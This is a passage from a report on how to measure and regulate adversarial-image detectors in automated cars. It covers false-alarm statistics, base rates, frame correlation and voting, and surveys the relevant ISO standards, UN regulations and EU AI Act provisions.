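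For a car, the number of false alarms per hour is more useful than the share of frames falsely flagged. If a detector runs for $T$ hours without a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is about $3/T$ per hour. Showing that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours of driving without any. If one occurs, the test must last about 4,700 hours to support the same claim.

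These limits account only for chance variation. They assume that the test frames are representative of the frames the car will see later, so even a large test on sunny frames cannot establish the false alarm rate in fog.

### When attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction $\pi$ of frames is malicious, and the detector has true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, then

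$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one frame in a million is malicious, and a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a million frames, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and very likely catch the one malicious frame, so about one alarm in a thousand is real.

Attacks are usually far more common in test sets than on the road, so alarms look much more reliable in tests than they would be in real driving. In the tests of the radial basis network, 12% of all frames had a black strip in them, and 96.4% of the flagged frames did. If the error rates stayed the same but one frame in a million were malicious, only about one alarm in 4,900 would be real.

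One in a million is only an illustration, because the real rate of attacks on public roads is unknown. Each attack also usually spans many frames. If a stickered sign is in view for five seconds, the car records 100 malicious frames. One malicious frame in a million then corresponds to one such sign in about 1,400 hours of driving. A detector with one false alarm every 100 hours would raise about 14 false alarms for every real attack. That may be acceptable if an alarm only starts further checks, but not if it makes the car brake hard.

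The same base rate also requires an extremely low false positive rate. For half of the alarms on single frames to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal frame in a million. To establish this, developers would need about three million independent normal frames without a false alarm, or 42 hours of driving if every frame were independent.

### Correlated frames and voting

Because successive frames are correlated, a long recording contains less evidence than its frame count suggests. For clips of $m$ frames with a correlation of $\rho$ between the detector's errors within a clip, a common approximation for the effective number of frames is

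$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 1,780 normal frames come from 89 clips of 20 frames each, and the correlation between frames in the same clip is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 170 independent frames. The upper limit on the false positive rate then rises from 0.17% to about 1.8%.

Frames from the same drive share a camera, a town and the weather, so the number of routes tested matters most for estimating how a detector will do on new routes. AD²'s test images all came from one route. If a detector raises no false alarms on a single route, the upper limit on the share of routes that would produce a false alarm is still 95%, at 95% confidence. Reducing that limit to 5% takes 59 routes without a false alarm.

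At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 72 wrongly flagged frames an hour could make the car brake 72 times if they are spread out, but only four times if they come in bursts of 18. Test results should therefore include the number of separate bursts as well as the share of flagged frames.

Voting can cut false alarms enormously on paper. Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises an alarm only if it flags at least three of the last five frames. If the errors are independent, the probability of a wrong vote is about

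$$\binom{5}{3} \times 0.001^3 = 10^{-8}$$

With a vote after every frame, that means about one false alarm every 1,400 hours. In the earlier model of correlated frames, a correlation of $r = 0.1$ raises the probability of a wrong vote to about 0.01%, or about seven false alarms an hour. Even $r = 0.001$ gives one every 14 hours. If one five-frame sequence in a million shows an attack, about 99% of alarms are real when errors are independent, but only about 1% are real when $r = 0.1$.

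Voting also doesn't add test data. A recording of 1,780 successive frames contains 356 separate groups of five. If none produces a false alarm, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 0.84% per group. A car processes 14,400 groups an hour, so the test still can't rule out about 120 false alarms an hour. Developers can claim a lower rate only by assuming that errors are independent or by testing for longer.

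### What standards and regulators ask

The main standards and regulations for automated cars mostly require manufacturers to identify risks, choose suitable measures and justify those choices with evidence. None appears to set a pass mark for detecting adversarial images.

ISO 21448 (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed, such as a camera system misreading a sign in low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so it is more relevant to a detector's hard negatives than to attacks. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it define safety requirements for the AI, justify their choice of data, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and monitor the system after release.

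ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) deals with deliberate attacks. Manufacturers have to identify threats, rate how feasible and how harmful each one is, and decide how to treat the risk. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technologies, so a manufacturer that judged a printed patch too unreliable to be a serious threat could leave out a detector and still comply.

ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems. Chen and Wang consider both it and the newer ISO 21448 inadequate for AI whose behaviour is probabilistic. They finished their thesis in September 2024, before ISO/PAS 8800 came out. That document addresses AI directly but lets manufacturers decide how much error is acceptable.

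*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is binding in countries that apply it. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries outside Europe also use. An authority may approve a vehicle type only if the manufacturer has exhaustively assessed the vehicle's cybersecurity risks, taken proportionate measures against them and tested those measures sufficiently. The vehicle must also have measures to "detect and prevent cyber-attacks". Manufacturers must be able to analyse attempted attacks afterwards and report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether their defences still work.

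The regulation's specifications for vehicles don't mention a detector for adversarial images. A manufacturer could meet the duty to detect attacks with software that monitors the car's data network, unless its risk assessment calls for more. Approval authorities also have no common numerical pass mark. Each adopts its own minimum performance levels and must tell the others what they are before first granting an approval on that basis.

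It is also debatable whether a sticker on a stop sign counts as a cyber-attack. UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and someone who puts up a sticker never touches the car. Signal injection fits better, since the regulation's list of threats includes interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, although it classes this as an attack on a vehicle's connectivity. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an authority could still ask about stickers.

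The new UN rules on automated driving are broader. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted them in June 2026. They include a UN Regulation, which relies on approval by an authority, and a global technical regulation for countries with other systems. The UN Regulation, number 185 in draft, isn't in force yet. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

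The technical regulation requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that follows vehicle rules. Manufacturers also have to write a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley adds that the regulation doesn't prescribe a single performance figure. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes both sets of rules as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Requiring one particular detector would fit poorly with this approach.

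The rules could still give manufacturers a reason to use detectors. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the required level of safety as that of a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and a manufacturer could use a tested detector to help argue that its car would too. An assessor could then ask for the detector's false alarm rate and its results against adaptive attackers.

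How authorities apply the rules will depend partly on guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document for the forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026 that covers test environments, the structure of safety cases and monitoring after release. A separate proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would broaden the wording on which cybersecurity problems manufacturers report, from a compromised safety-relevant control unit to any cybersecurity threat to such a unit. A sticker that fools a camera doesn't compromise a control unit, so the broader wording might lead manufacturers to report more attacks on perception. Their reports could eventually provide the missing figures on how common attacks are.

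Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses adversarial images most directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err (adversarial examples). The article sets no required detection rate, and a provider could rely on other measures instead of detection, such as a hardened network.

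Article 15 has little direct force for cars because the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts products under the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of its duties, including this one. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. The existing rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), predate the Act. The Commission could later amend them to require detection of adversarial inputs, but it would first have to decide how to test compliance.
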